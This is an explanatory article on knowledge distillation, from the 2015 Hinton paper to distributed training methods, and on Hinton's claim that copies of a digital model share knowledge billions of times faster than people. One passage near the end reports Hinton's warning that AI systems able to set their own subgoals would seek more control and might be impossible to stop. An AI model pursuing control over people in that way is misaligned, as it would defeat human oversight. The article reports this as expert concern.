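# Geoffrey Hinton's 2015 distillation paper and his argument that digital minds share knowledge faster than people

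## What is distillation, and what did the 2015 paper show?

Distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name. All three worked at Google, and they wanted a network that would do nearly as well as one that took much more computation to run. Since 2023, Geoffrey Hinton has drawn on the idea in a warning about AI. He says people can teach each other only by something like distillation, which is slow, while copies of one digital model can also pool what they learn by averaging the numbers inside them. That argument depends on how distillation works and what counts as the knowledge in a network, and the 2015 paper takes a position on both.

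A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each object that the photograph could show. Between the input and output are layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number from the previous layer by the weight of that connection, which is adjustable, and adds up the products. It then passes on the sum, usually replacing it with zero if it is negative. Hinton often calls the weights "connection strengths". Training starts from random weights. A computer runs some examples through the network, measures the error in the output and calculates a small change to each weight that would reduce the error. The list of these changes is called the gradient. The computer makes the changes and repeats the process many times with more examples.

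How much a network can learn from one example depends partly on how much information the example contains. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A label that picks out one of N equally likely answers contains log₂ N bits, or about 3.3 bits for ten digits and about 13.8 bits for 14,000 speech sounds.

### The problem and its earlier solutions

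Ten networks that start from different random weights and train on the same data will make somewhat different mistakes, so averaging their predictions cancels many of the mistakes. Such a group is called an ensemble, and Hinton, Vinyals and Dean remark in *Dark knowledge*, a set of slides on the same work, that ensembles win almost every machine-learning competition. But ten networks need ten times the computation for every request, and a service with many users has to answer quickly and at low cost. Hinton and colleagues compare this to insects, whose larvae have a body for feeding and whose adults have a quite different one for travel and reproduction. On this view, a company can train a cumbersome model as long as it can turn that model into a light one for use.

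Hinton and his colleagues credited the idea to Rich Caruana and collaborators, who had published it in 2006 as "model compression". In *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024), Boix-Adserà also traces the method to the 2006 paper and credits the 2015 paper with making it popular. Ba and Caruana explain in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* that the 2006 team ran unlabelled data through a large ensemble, recorded its scores and trained a single small network on them. The small network had a thousand times fewer weights and was often just as accurate.

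Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, a history of his own laboratory's work, dates distillation to 1991, when he described "collapsing" one network into another. *Adaptive History Compression for Learning to Divide and Conquer* (Schmidhuber, 1991) does describe one network learning to predict the internal activity and outputs of a second, ideally until the second became obsolete, but it did not use the softened probabilities that define the 2015 method.

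### Knowledge as a function

Hinton and colleagues suspected that researchers' tendency to equate a trained network's knowledge with its weights had held the idea back. That view makes it hard to see how anyone could change a network's form and keep its knowledge. They proposed treating knowledge as "a learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors", where a vector is a list of numbers. Two networks that give the same output for every input then have the same knowledge, even if they differ in size and share no weights. The advice in the slides is to forget the models in the ensemble and "focus on the function".

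The mapping also includes the probabilities a network gives to wrong answers. A network that sorts photographs gives some probability to every label, and the small probabilities of the wrong labels follow a pattern. In the paper's example, a good network shown a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" only a tiny probability, but one many times higher than it gives "carrot". Ordinary training rewards only a high probability for the correct label, so the ordering of the wrong labels is a side effect. Yet this ordering shows how the network generalizes to images outside its training data, which is what a student network most needs to learn and can't get from the correct labels alone.

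### The method, step by step

The last layer of such a network produces one raw score per possible answer (the technical word is logit). A function called softmax turns the raw scores z into probabilities q:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which is ordinarily 1. A higher T shrinks the differences between the scores before the exponential function magnifies them, so the probability spreads over more answers.

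Suppose a teacher looks at a handwritten 2 and, to keep the sums short, has only three answers to choose from.

| Answer | Raw score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.993 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.11 |

Both columns come from the same three scores, and both show that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7, but in the first column that difference has almost no effect on training. A student might already give 0.993 to the correct answer but split the remainder evenly between 3 and 7. At T = 1 its probabilities differ from the teacher's by about 0.003 at most, so training barely changes it. At T = 5 the same student is off by about 0.04 on two of the answers and by 0.09 on the third. These larger errors produce a gradient that pushes the score for 3 up and the score for 7 down. Another 2, with a different slant, might have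 its second and third scores the other way round, and over thousands of images the student learns which 2s resemble which other digits.

The teacher's probabilities at the raised temperature are called soft targets, whereas a hard target is 1 for the correct label and 0 for everything else. To distill the teacher, one runs a set of examples, possibly the original training data, through it at a high temperature and stores the soft targets. If the teacher is an ensemble, one first averages its members' predictions. The student then learns to match the soft targets on the same examples at the same temperature, and it uses T = 1 after training.

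If the correct labels are available, it helps to use them too. The student's loss, the number that training tries to make small, then has two parts. Each is a cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, which is smallest when the student's probabilities q equal the target probabilities p. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, write the sum in a form equivalent to this:

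loss = (1 − α) · T² · (cross-entropy with soft targets, at temperature T) + α · (cross-entropy with correct labels, at temperature 1)

Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results by giving the correct labels considerably less weight than the soft targets. They kept the labels because a small student usually cannot match the teacher exactly, and it does better if its errors lean towards the correct answer.

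The factor T² needs some explanation. Write v for the teacher's raw scores and z for the student's. The slope of the soft part of the loss with respect to one of the student's raw scores is

(1 / T) · (qᵢ − pᵢ)

and this slope feeds into every entry of the gradient. The first 1/T is there because softmax divides the scores by T. A second one hides in the bracket, since a high temperature flattens both sets of probabilities and brings them closer together. To see it, one can use the fact that exp(x) is close to 1 + x when x is small. With N possible answers, and with both sets of scores shifted so that they average zero, qᵢ is then roughly (1 + zᵢ/T) / N and pᵢ is roughly (1 + vᵢ/T) / N. The ones cancel, and the slope becomes approximately

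(zᵢ − vᵢ) / (N · T²)

Doubling an already high temperature T cuts the soft targets' influence on training to about a quarter, while the correct labels' influence stays the same. Multiplying the soft-target term of the loss by T² undoes this, so researchers can try different temperatures without upsetting the balance between the two.

Minimizing the squared difference between the two raw scores, ½(zᵢ − vᵢ)², also gives a slope proportional to zᵢ − vᵢ. Caruana's group had earlier trained students to match raw scores, so their approach is equivalent to distillation in the limit of a very high temperature. At lower temperatures, scores far below the average have little effect on the student's training. This may help, because the teacher's own training hardly constrained those scores and they could be mostly noise, or it may discard useful information. Ba and Caruana leaned toward the second view.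 They pointed out that the raw scores 10, 20, 30 and −10, 0, 10 give identical probabilities, so a student trained only on probabilities cannot distinguish them. In their experiments, matching raw scores beat matching unsoftened probabilities. Hinton and colleagues left the choice of temperature to experiment.

### What the experiments found

The first tests used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units. To reduce overfitting, the tendency to memorize training examples at the expense of new ones, the researchers switched off random units during training (dropout) and shifted the images by up to two pixels. The teacher made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network, with two hidden layers of 800 units and trained without either technique, made 146. When the same small network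 was also trained to match the teacher's soft targets at a temperature of 20, it made 74.

That closes about nine-tenths of the gap, even though the student was never trained on shifted images. The soft targets passed on what the teacher had gained from them. The student was still fairly large, with roughly 1.3 million weights to the teacher's 2.4 million. Every temperature above 8 worked about equally well for students with 300 or more units per layer, but temperatures between 2.5 and 4 were clearly best when there were only 30. Hinton and his co-authors took this as a strong sign that a very small student does better to ignore the lowest scores.

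In another test, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images, so it could learn about 3s only from the probability that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 test images of a 3, so it got 87% of the 3s right. Most of its errors on 3s occurred because of a constant, called a bias, that is included in the raw score for each digit. Training without any 3s had left the bias for 3 much too low. Raising it by 3.5 cut the errors on 3s to 14, so the student got 98.6% of them right. The researchers chose 3.5 because it gave the best result on the test images themselves, so the figure is somewhat inflated, but adjusting one number could not have taught the student what a 3 looks like. When the student trained only on images of 7s and 8s, it got 47.3% of all test digits wrong, which fell to 13.2% after a similar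 correction.

The speech experiments tested distillation on a harder problem than recognizing digits, using a slightly outdated version of the network behind voice search on Android phones. The network had eight hidden layers and about 85 million weights, and for each short slice of sound it chose among 14,000 labels for fragments of speech. The team trained ten such networks, identical except for their random starting weights, on about 2,000 hours of spoken English, or 700 million examples. They then distilled the ten into one network the same size as each of the ten.

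The original network labelled 58.9% of the slices correctly, the ensemble of ten 61.1%, and the distilled network 60.8%. The distilled network therefore kept about 86% of the ensemble's gain with a tenth of the computation needed to run it. The share of words the full system got wrong, which is what a user would notice, fell from 10.9% to 10.7% with either the ensemble or the distilled network. This improvement is small, and the paper gives no margin of error for it.

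The most telling result for Hinton's later argument came from training on less data. The researchers gave a fresh copy of the speech network only 3% of the training set, about 20 million examples or 60 hours of speech. With ordinary labels it reached 44.5% accuracy and then got worse, so they had to stop training early. With soft targets from a network that had trained on everything, it settled at 57.0% without early stopping, less than two points below the result for the full data. The explanation in the slides is that a hard label puts at most log N bits of constraint on the function the student has to learn, while the soft targets for the same slice of sound give a number for each of the 14,000 possibilities.

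The experiment shows that a teacher can pass on what it has learned with far fewer examples than it took to learn it. It does not show that 60 hours of speech are enough to learn the task without a teacher, because the teacher needed all 2,000 hours and the student benefited indirectly from the other 1,940. Boix-Adserà has since proved a theorem that has a similar implication. If the students under consideration can in principle copy every possible teacher arbitrarily closely, the number of examples needed depends only on the acceptable error and the acceptable risk of failure, and does not grow with the size of the models. However, the theorem does not provide an efficient procedure for finding the right student.

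### How much of the function gets across

All these results measure accuracy, which is only indirect evidence of knowledge if knowledge is the whole mapping from inputs to outputs. The teacher made 67 errors on the digits and the student made 74, but they may have made them on different images. In 2021, Stanton and colleagues addressed this point by distinguishing generalization, which is how often the student is right on new data, from fidelity, which is how closely its predictions match the teacher's.

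On an easy digit task, Stanton and colleagues could get a teacher and a student of the same design to agree on more than 99% of test images by using enough training examples. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a larger network and a student of the same design agreed much less often, even after the researchers added artificial images to the training set. The student was large enough to copy its teacher exactly, since it had the same number of weights. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to optimization, because the training procedure did not find that copy and the two networks disagreed even on images the student had trained on. In some of these runs the student was more accurate than its teacher, which would be impossible for an exact copy.

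They conclude that distillation often improves a student but often transfers very little of the teacher's knowledge in the strict sense. That seems a fair reading for the networks they tested, but it is awkward for the 2015 paper, whose definition implies that a student that scores as well as its teacher but gives different answers has learned something else. This hardly matters for the original purpose of producing a network that works well and takes little compute to run. It matters more when distillation is used to measure how much one mind can pass on to another.

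### The specialists, then and now

An experiment on photographs in the 2015 paper remained half finished. Google had an internal collection of 100 million images with 15,000 labels. Its best network for them had taken about six months to train on many machines, with replicas of the network exchanging gradients through a central server, and training an ensemble of such networks would have taken years. The team therefore trained 61 specialists, each on 300 classes that the main network tended to confuse, such as types of bridge or models of car. Each specialist grouped all other classes into a single "dustbin" class. It started with a copy of the main network's weights and needed only a few days of further training. Although the paper defines knowledge without reference to weights, copying them was the obvious shortcut when the receiving network had a suitable shape.

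Adding the specialists to the main network raised accuracy from 25.0% to 26.1%, but this gain came from an ensemble that still used all its networks. Hinton and colleagues say at the end of the paper that they had not yet shown that the specialists' knowledge could be put back into the single large network.

Developers of language models now do something very similar. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so a teacher can supply soft targets at each position in a text. In the classical form, the student trains on a fixed set of texts, often the teacher's own, and gets no guidance on how to continue after a mistake the teacher would not have made. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies guidance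 along the way.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek built its 2026 V4 models by training separate experts for different domains and then using on-policy distillation to combine them into a single model. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach for another language model, with twelve specialists in fields such as mathematics, coding and safety.

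## Why does Hinton say digital minds share knowledge faster than people?

Separately trained networks, like DeepSeek's experts, can teach another network through their outputs. Identical copies of one network have a second option, which is to combine the changes to their weights directly. Hinton argues that people have only the first option and that it is far slower. His argument goes roughly like this:

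1. A digital computer carries out its instructions exactly, so many machines can run the same network with the same connection strengths.
2. Each copy can learn from different data, such as a different part of the internet.
3. Each copy works out how it would change its connection strengths to absorb what it saw. The copies send each other these changes and all apply the average, so every copy gains from the data that the others saw. They are still identical afterwards, so they can do it again.
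4. No two brains are alike. One person's neurons behave and connect slightly differently from another's, so a full list of one person's connection strengths would be useless to anyone else.
5. People therefore have to teach by producing outputs, mostly sentences, for others to imitate. This is a form of distillation.
6. A sentence contains about a hundred bits, while the copies of a large model exchange about a trillion bits at a time. The copies are therefore billions of times better at sharing than people are.

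Nearly all of this is in Hinton's June 2025 interview with Steven Bartlett, host of the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. The Singju Post transcribed the interview as *Godfather of AI* (2025).

### Mortal computation

The contrast between computers and brains comes from their hardware. Hinton explains in the lecture abstract *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that engineers designed digital computers so that a person could tell them exactly what to do. This takes precise manufacturing and a lot of energy, but it lets the same model run on physically different machines. If one machine breaks, the stored weights work just as well on another, which is why Hinton calls the model immortal.

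A digital chip uses part of its energy to hold each switch at either 0 or 1, so that small differences between switches don't matter. An analog circuit can instead represent a number as a voltage and use the physics of its components to do the arithmetic. This can take much less power, but no two components are exactly alike, so the same weights would give somewhat different results on another chip.

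A computer that learns may not need to be so exact. It could adjust its weights to suit the quirks of its own components, if someone finds a learning procedure that works without an accurate model of those quirks. Hinton calls this mortal computation, because the knowledge dies with the hardware. A newer machine can still acquire the knowledge by learning to mimic the older machine's outputs, which is effectively distillation. This works across different hardware because the newer machine has to match only the outputs, not the weights. But Hinton wrote that this kind of education is "a slow and painful process".

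The outputs people share are mostly words. Hinton gave Bartlett a deliberately simple model of what happens when someone listens. The listener's brain predicts each next word, then adjusts its connections to make the word that came more likely. After "fish and", the listener learns very little from "chips" but a lot from "cucumber". In information theory, a word to which the listener gave probability p contains log₂(1/p) bits. If "chips" had a probability of 0.9, it contains 0.15 bits, and if "cucumber" had a probability of 1 in 10,000, it contains 13.3 bits.

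A listener also hears only the word the speaker chose. Speech therefore doesn't convey the probabilities of the other possible answers, and those probabilities are a large part of why distillation is efficient.

Digital hardware therefore uses a lot of energy to make exact copies possible. Hinton prefers digital computation as long as that energy is available, according to *Frontiers of AI*, an attendee's notes on a talk he gave in Toronto in 2025. He had reached a similar view by 2023, after looking at how a brain might imitate the ways artificial networks reuse weights. A network that processes images, for example, can apply one set of weights at every position in the picture. In *Can the brain do weight-sharing?*, his abstract for a workshop talk, Hinton noted that biologically plausible models typically try to get this effect by reusing weights at different times. He concluded that the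 main advantage of digital intelligence is having many copies of exactly the same model on different hardware, which biology cannot do.

### Why averaging works

Copies can pool what they learn by averaging because the gradient for a batch of examples is itself an average. Suppose that K copies start with the same weights w and that each copy processes its own batch of n examples. Write g(x) for the gradient on a single example x. Copy k then calculates

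Gₖ = (1/n) · Σ g(x), summed over the n examples in batch k

and the average over all the copies is

(1/K) · Σₖ Gₖ = (1/(K·n)) · Σ g(x), summed over all K·n examples

The right-hand side is exactly what a single network would have calculated if it had processed all the batches itself. Every copy now makes the same update,

new w = w + η · (average gradient)

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. Each copy ends up with the weights it would have had after one step on everyone's data.

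A network with a single weight is enough to show this. It multiplies its input by the weight, which starts at 2.4. If the error is half the squared difference between target and output, the gradient for one example is (target − output) × input. Two copies of the network, A and B, get two examples each.

| Copy | Input | Target | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| A | 2 | 5 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
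| B | 1 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| B | 2 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 1.4 |

Copy A's average gradient is 0.5 and copy B's is 1.5, so the average of the two is 1.0, the same as the average of all four gradients. With a learning rate of 0.1, both copies move their weight from 2.4 to 2.5. Hinton used the same two numbers when he explained learning to Bartlett as one neuron giving another 2.5 "votes" for turning on instead of 2.4.

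Hinton sometimes says that the copies average their gradients and sometimes that they average their weights. For a single step, both give the same result. Separately, copy A would have moved to 2.45 and copy B to 2.55, and the average of those weights is again 2.5. Averaging matches pooled training exactly only if the copies start from identical weights, have batches of equal size and average after every step. If they take several steps before averaging, they calculate their later gradients from different weights, so the result is only approximately the same.

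The replicas of Google's image network that Hinton and colleagues described in 2015 shared gradients in much this way, though only to speed up training. A central server sent each replica new weights that reflected every gradient it had received since that replica's last update. The replicas did not wait for each other, so some gradients came from slightly outdated weights. The 2015 paper thus describes both methods of sharing knowledge that Hinton would later compare, passing gradients between copies of one network and passing soft targets from a teacher to a student.

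### A trillion bits against a hundred

Hinton gave his fullest account of the numbers in February 2026 to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, in the podcast *Machine Learning*. A sentence, he said, contains perhaps a hundred bits. If a model has a trillion weights, its copies share on the order of a trillion bits each time they exchange gradients. The ratio is

10¹² / 10² = 10¹⁰

or ten billion.

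Hinton's units vary between interviews. He told both Bartlett and Mitchell that people share about a hundred bits per sentence, or ten bits per second if the speaker and listener are lucky. For machines, he gave Bartlett a rate of trillions of bits per second but gave Mitchell a trillion bits "per episode of sharing". In June 2026 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits, again without a unit of time (quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*).

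The amount of information copies of a model share per exchange depends on the model's size, while the amount they share per second also depends on how often they synchronize and how fast their connections are. At one trillion bits per second, digital minds would share information a hundred billion times faster than people do at ten bits per second. That ratio is ten times the ratio per exchange. The two would be equal if an exchange took as long as a sentence, which is ten seconds at Hinton's rates. He generally rounds the result to "billions of times", which is consistent with both ratios.

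At ten bits per second, a person would have to talk nonstop for about 3,200 years to transmit a trillion bits. Hinton told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, that people live for only about two billion seconds. Someone who spent all of them listening would receive 20 billion bits, a fiftieth of what the copies send in one exchange.

However, the two figures measure different things. The hundred bits are an estimate of the information in something a person says, which is an output, while the trillion bits come from counting one bit for each weight. In 2015 Hinton and his colleagues warned against equating a network's knowledge with its weights. The ratio shows how much more data the copies can send each other, but it would be a ratio of knowledge only if each weight's bit gave the other copies new information.

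### How the argument changed Hinton's mind

Hinton made the claim in his first interviews after announcing that he was leaving Google. On May 2, 2023, he told the BBC that digital minds were like 10,000 people who all automatically knew whatever any one of them learned. He did not quantify this sharing in bits. Taylor (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' warns of 'nightmare scenario'*, quotes that interview and another, with *MIT Technology Review*, in which Hinton said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. On May 3, at a technology conference, he described how people share knowledge. If he learned a lot about quantum mechanics, he said, getting someone else to understand it would be a long and painful process, as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

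By that autumn, Hinton regularly made this argument in his lectures. In October 2023 he gave a Toronto audience two reasons for his alarm: the rapid progress of large language models, and the advantage digital systems gain by copying themselves and sharing information (Sorensen, 2023). In his Romanes Lecture at Oxford in early 2024, which Gardels described in *Noema*, he again contrasted mortal computation with thousands of identical agents that pool what they learn. That December, in Stockholm to accept the Nobel Prize in Physics, he said that better sharing "probably means that digital intelligence is just a better form of intelligence". According to Kalvapalle (2024), he added that this was what had made him so worried.

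Hinton gave Kantrowitz a fuller history in June 2026, saying that two things together had made him see the danger. The first was that chatbots at Google could explain why a joke was funny, which he had long treated as a test of real understanding (CEOInterviews, *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*). The second was digital AI's ability to share knowledge. He had always believed that making digital AI work more like a brain would make it smarter, but then he suddenly realized that it already had something much better than a brain has (CEOInterviews, *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*).

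Hinton also points to how much chatbots know. In an exchange reproduced by Digital Scholarship, he told the television journalist Scott Pelley that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and a human brain about 100 trillion, yet a chatbot knew far more than a person. He took this as a sign that chatbots have a better way of getting knowledge into their connections. Sharing is part of his explanation, because many copies working in parallel can read far more text than any one person. But he also credits backpropagation, the procedure that calculates the gradient, which he thinks is very good at packing a lot of experience into relatively few connections.

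Knowing more is also different from being more intelligent. In May 2023 Hinton told the BBC that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, far exceeded any person in general knowledge but was not as good at reasoning. His conclusion in Stockholm was a prediction about where such systems would end up, and he qualified it with "probably".

Better sharing also doesn't give an AI system any reason to act against people, so Hinton relies on a separate argument about goals for this part of his warning. Brown reported that Hinton expects someone to eventually give AI systems the ability to create their own subgoals, and expects the systems to quickly find that having more control helps them achieve other goals. In Hinton's view, people might then be unable to resist because the systems share knowledge faster than people do. In the abstract of his lecture on digital and biological intelligence, he wrote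 that we probably could not stop a digital superintelligence that wanted to take control, so the most urgent research question is how to make sure that it never wants to.

With Mitchell, Hinton extended the argument to AI agents that act in the real world. A single network can process a collection of images very fast, so extra copies are convenient but not essential. But an agent can't speed up experiences that have their own pace, such as a conversation with someone who takes a while to reply, so the only way to get more of them in the same time is to have more copies. If a thousand copies each spend a day on such a task and then average what they learned, each can draw on a thousand days of experience.

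## How much knowledge do copies of a model exchange when they share weights?

Hinton's figure of a trillion bits counts one bit for each weight. Copies in ordinary training send far more, because each number in a gradient usually takes up at least 16 bits and the copies send the whole gradient again at every step. But engineers can leave out more than 99% of this traffic and still get a model that is about as good. The missing bits can't have contained much that the other copies needed, so the number of bits sent is a poor measure of the knowledge gained.

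### Training with less traffic

Fast links between thousands of chips are expensive, especially if the chips are in different cities. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", that works with slower links. The copies start with identical weights, and each trains alone on its own share of the data for, say, 100 steps. The method then averages the changes in the copies' weights, applies the average to the starting weights, and begins the next round from the result. It also uses momentum, which carries part of the change from earlier rounds into the next.

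In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a model with a billion weights on 250 billion tokens. They synchronized each part of the network once every 100 steps and rounded each exchanged number to 4 bits. The copies exchanged 11 terabytes of data, 400 times less than the 4,418 terabytes exchanged in ordinary training. Both methods ended with the same loss, 2.45. The model trained with less communication scored slightly better on two tests of common sense and 2.3 points worse on a test of school science.

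Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) went further in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, with a method called SparseLoCo. Each copy sends only the largest entries of its update, rounded to 2 bits. It adds the remainder to its next update, so a small change that keeps recurring is eventually sent too. The researchers compared the methods using eight copies of a model with 512 million weights. The totals below are the size of each message multiplied by the number of messages. Actual network traffic also depends on how the machines pass messages along.

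| Method | Entries sent | Size of message | Messages | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2,494 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 17.2 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

SparseLoCo sent almost 900 times less data than ordinary training, and its loss was 0.01 higher, which means that the model typically gave the correct next token about 1% less probability. SparseLoCo also did better than DiLoCo, which sent every entry at the same intervals. Sarfi and colleagues suspect that the unsent parts of its updates, which each copy saves up, have the same effect as momentum.

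These methods also work on larger models. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used SparseLoCo to train a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. Up to 20 participants at a time each trained a copy for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 65.6% for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text in a conventional data center. It scored lower on some other tests, and the models differed in too many ways for a controlled comparison.

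*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) described a version that keeps training when some copies fail. In a simulation with eight data centers, it needed links of 0.84 gigabits per second, while ordinary training needed 198. In real training runs, models trained this way averaged 64.1% on benchmark tests, against 64.4% for ordinary training.

### How much a weight can store

Compression experiments show how many bits the copies can leave out, but not how much knowledge the remaining bits contain. The copies can't end up with more knowledge than the finished model can hold, so its storage capacity gives an upper limit.

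Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this capacity by training small language models on random sequences, which have no patterns and so can be predicted only by memorizing them. The researchers calculated how many fewer bits it would take to write down the sequences using the model's predictions. This measures knowledge by what the model does, as the 2015 paper recommended, rather than by the size of its weight file. As the researchers added more data, the total rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a different family of small models, which stored only about 0.8 bits per weight.

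By these estimates, a model with a trillion weights can hold between 0.8 and 3.6 trillion bits. Hinton's figure of a trillion bits is reasonable for all the knowledge in such a model, but far too high for what one exchange adds. If every exchange gave the copies a trillion new bits, the model would be full before the fourth exchange ended, but training takes thousands of exchanges. The billion-weight model that Douillard and colleagues trained could hold about 3.6 billion bits at the higher estimate. In ordinary training, its two copies exchanged about ten million times that many bits. Even in the low-traffic version, they exchanged about 25,000 times as much as the model could store.

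Hinton still has a strong reply, which is that even big corrections would leave a large gap. If copies shared only a thousandth of a trillion bits, that would still be a billion, or ten million times the hundred bits in a sentence. In the run over the internet, SparseLoCo sent one entry in 64 and used 14 bits for each, 2 for the value and 12 for its position. That is about 0.22 bits per weight, so each copy sent about 16 billion bits per 21-minute round. A person speaking at Hinton's ten bits per second would convey about 13,000 bits in that time, so each copy sent over a million times as many.

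The same run allows a rough estimate of the knowledge gained:

- At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 72 billion weights can store about 260 billion bits.
- The amount of text and the average number of participants imply about 5,500 rounds of training.
- The model therefore gained at most about 47 million bits per round on average, or 37,000 bits per second.

That is nearly 4,000 times Hinton's rate for speech. The estimate is accurate only to within an order of magnitude, because Morris and colleagues measured capacity on random data and in models with fewer than seven million weights. A larger group of machines could also learn faster. But on this estimate, machines share knowledge thousands of times faster than people do, even though they send bits millions of times faster.

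### Sharing through predictions

Hinton co-wrote *Large Scale Distributed Neural Network Training Through Online Distillation* (Anil, Pereyra and colleagues, 2018), in which two networks shared knowledge by distillation, the method he now calls slow when people use it. The team wanted to train on very large datasets with more machines than gradient sharing could use. Averaging over more examples makes a gradient more accurate, but with diminishing returns. When they trained a language model on web text, going from 128 graphics processors to 256 did not reduce the number of steps, and each step took longer.

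They therefore divided 256 processors into two groups, which trained separate networks of the same design on different random parts of the text. Within each group, the processors averaged their gradients as usual. After an initial period, each group also trained its network to match the other network's predictions, a method the researchers called codistillation. Each group kept a copy of the other's weights, replaced it every 50 steps, and used it only to compute those predictions. The groups never averaged their weights with each other.

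The pair matched the best result of a single group of 128 processors in half as many steps, then reached a lower error. To find out why, Anil and colleagues also trained both groups on the same data. Those groups did only slightly better than a single group, so most of the benefit came from what each network had learned from text that the other had not seen. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, codistillation reached 75% accuracy in 5,250 steps instead of 7,250. The networks also helped each other while both were still bad at the task.

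Delays harmed codistillation much less than gradient sharing. Using predictions from weights that were 50 steps old did little or no harm, and waiting 100 or 250 steps between exchanges slowed learning only slightly. Old gradients can make training unstable because a gradient applies to the exact weights a machine used to calculate it.

Sodhani, Delalleau and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Codistillation for Distributed Training*, had pairs of networks send each other predictions instead of weights, a method called codistillation. Their image network's weights take up 800 million bits, and its predictions for one photograph take up 32,000. The pairs matched the accuracy of ordinary training with up to 1,000 times fewer bits per step. Results with more than two networks were mixed. Four networks did no better than two on ImageNet, and accuracy fell sharply when the researchers tried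 to use the extra networks to halve the number of training steps again. These results don't show that codistillation could replace weight sharing among the thousands of copies Hinton has in mind.

### When averaging stops working

The 2018 study also explained why averaging networks' weights makes no sense unless the networks are extremely similar. Two different sets of weights can produce the same function, but their average may produce a different one.

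Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by a second. Network A has the weights 1 and 4, and network B has 4 and 1. Both multiply their input by 4, so they have the same knowledge in the 2015 paper's sense. A network with the average of their weights, 2.5 and 2.5, multiplies its input by 6.25.

In a large network, whole units can also swap positions. The fifth unit in a layer might respond to curves in one network and to corners in another, although both networks recognize the same objects. Outputs don't have this problem because the training data fix what each one means, so the output for "cat" stands for cats in both networks.

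Copies that start from the same weights and synchronize often stay close enough for their weights to be averaged, and DiLoCo depends on this. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) notes that each synchronization resets the disagreement between copies to zero, and that ignoring failed synchronizations can make training unstable. According to *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), loss generally rises as the copies go longer between synchronizations, though larger models tolerate longer gaps. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) puts the limit of stability for language models at around 500 steps between synchronizations. Adding copies without adding data can also reduce quality, according to *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026).

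How the copies combine their updates also matters. When Sarfi and colleagues removed momentum from DiLoCo, which leaves plain averaging, the loss rose from 2.76 to 2.87. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the DiLoCo team at Google trained eight copies on chips of different speeds. The model averaged 37.6% on image tests when the central server waited for all eight copies before merging their updates, but only 25.7% when it merged updates as soon as any copy was ready, usually one copy at a time. Waiting briefly so that more copies could join each merge raised the score to 37.0%.

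DiLoCo's good results also come from favorable conditions, since each copy trains on a similar share of the same large body of text. Sarfi and colleagues contrast this with federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data. One person's phone may hold very different data from another's, so researchers have developed corrections to keep the copies' updates from diverging. Hinton's agents would be closer to the federated case, because each spends a day on a different task before they average what they learned. DeepSeek combined its specialized experts by distillation rather than averaging.

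All of this sharing happens during training. Companies normally fix a chatbot's weights before they release it, so copies talking to different users do not exchange gradients. What one copy finds out can reach the others if the company later trains on the conversation, or if software saves a note that another copy reads. Such a note is text, so copies that rely on it share knowledge much as people do. Hinton's comparison with 10,000 people who learn as one fits copies in training much better than chatbots in use.

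### What a teacher passes on without mentioning it

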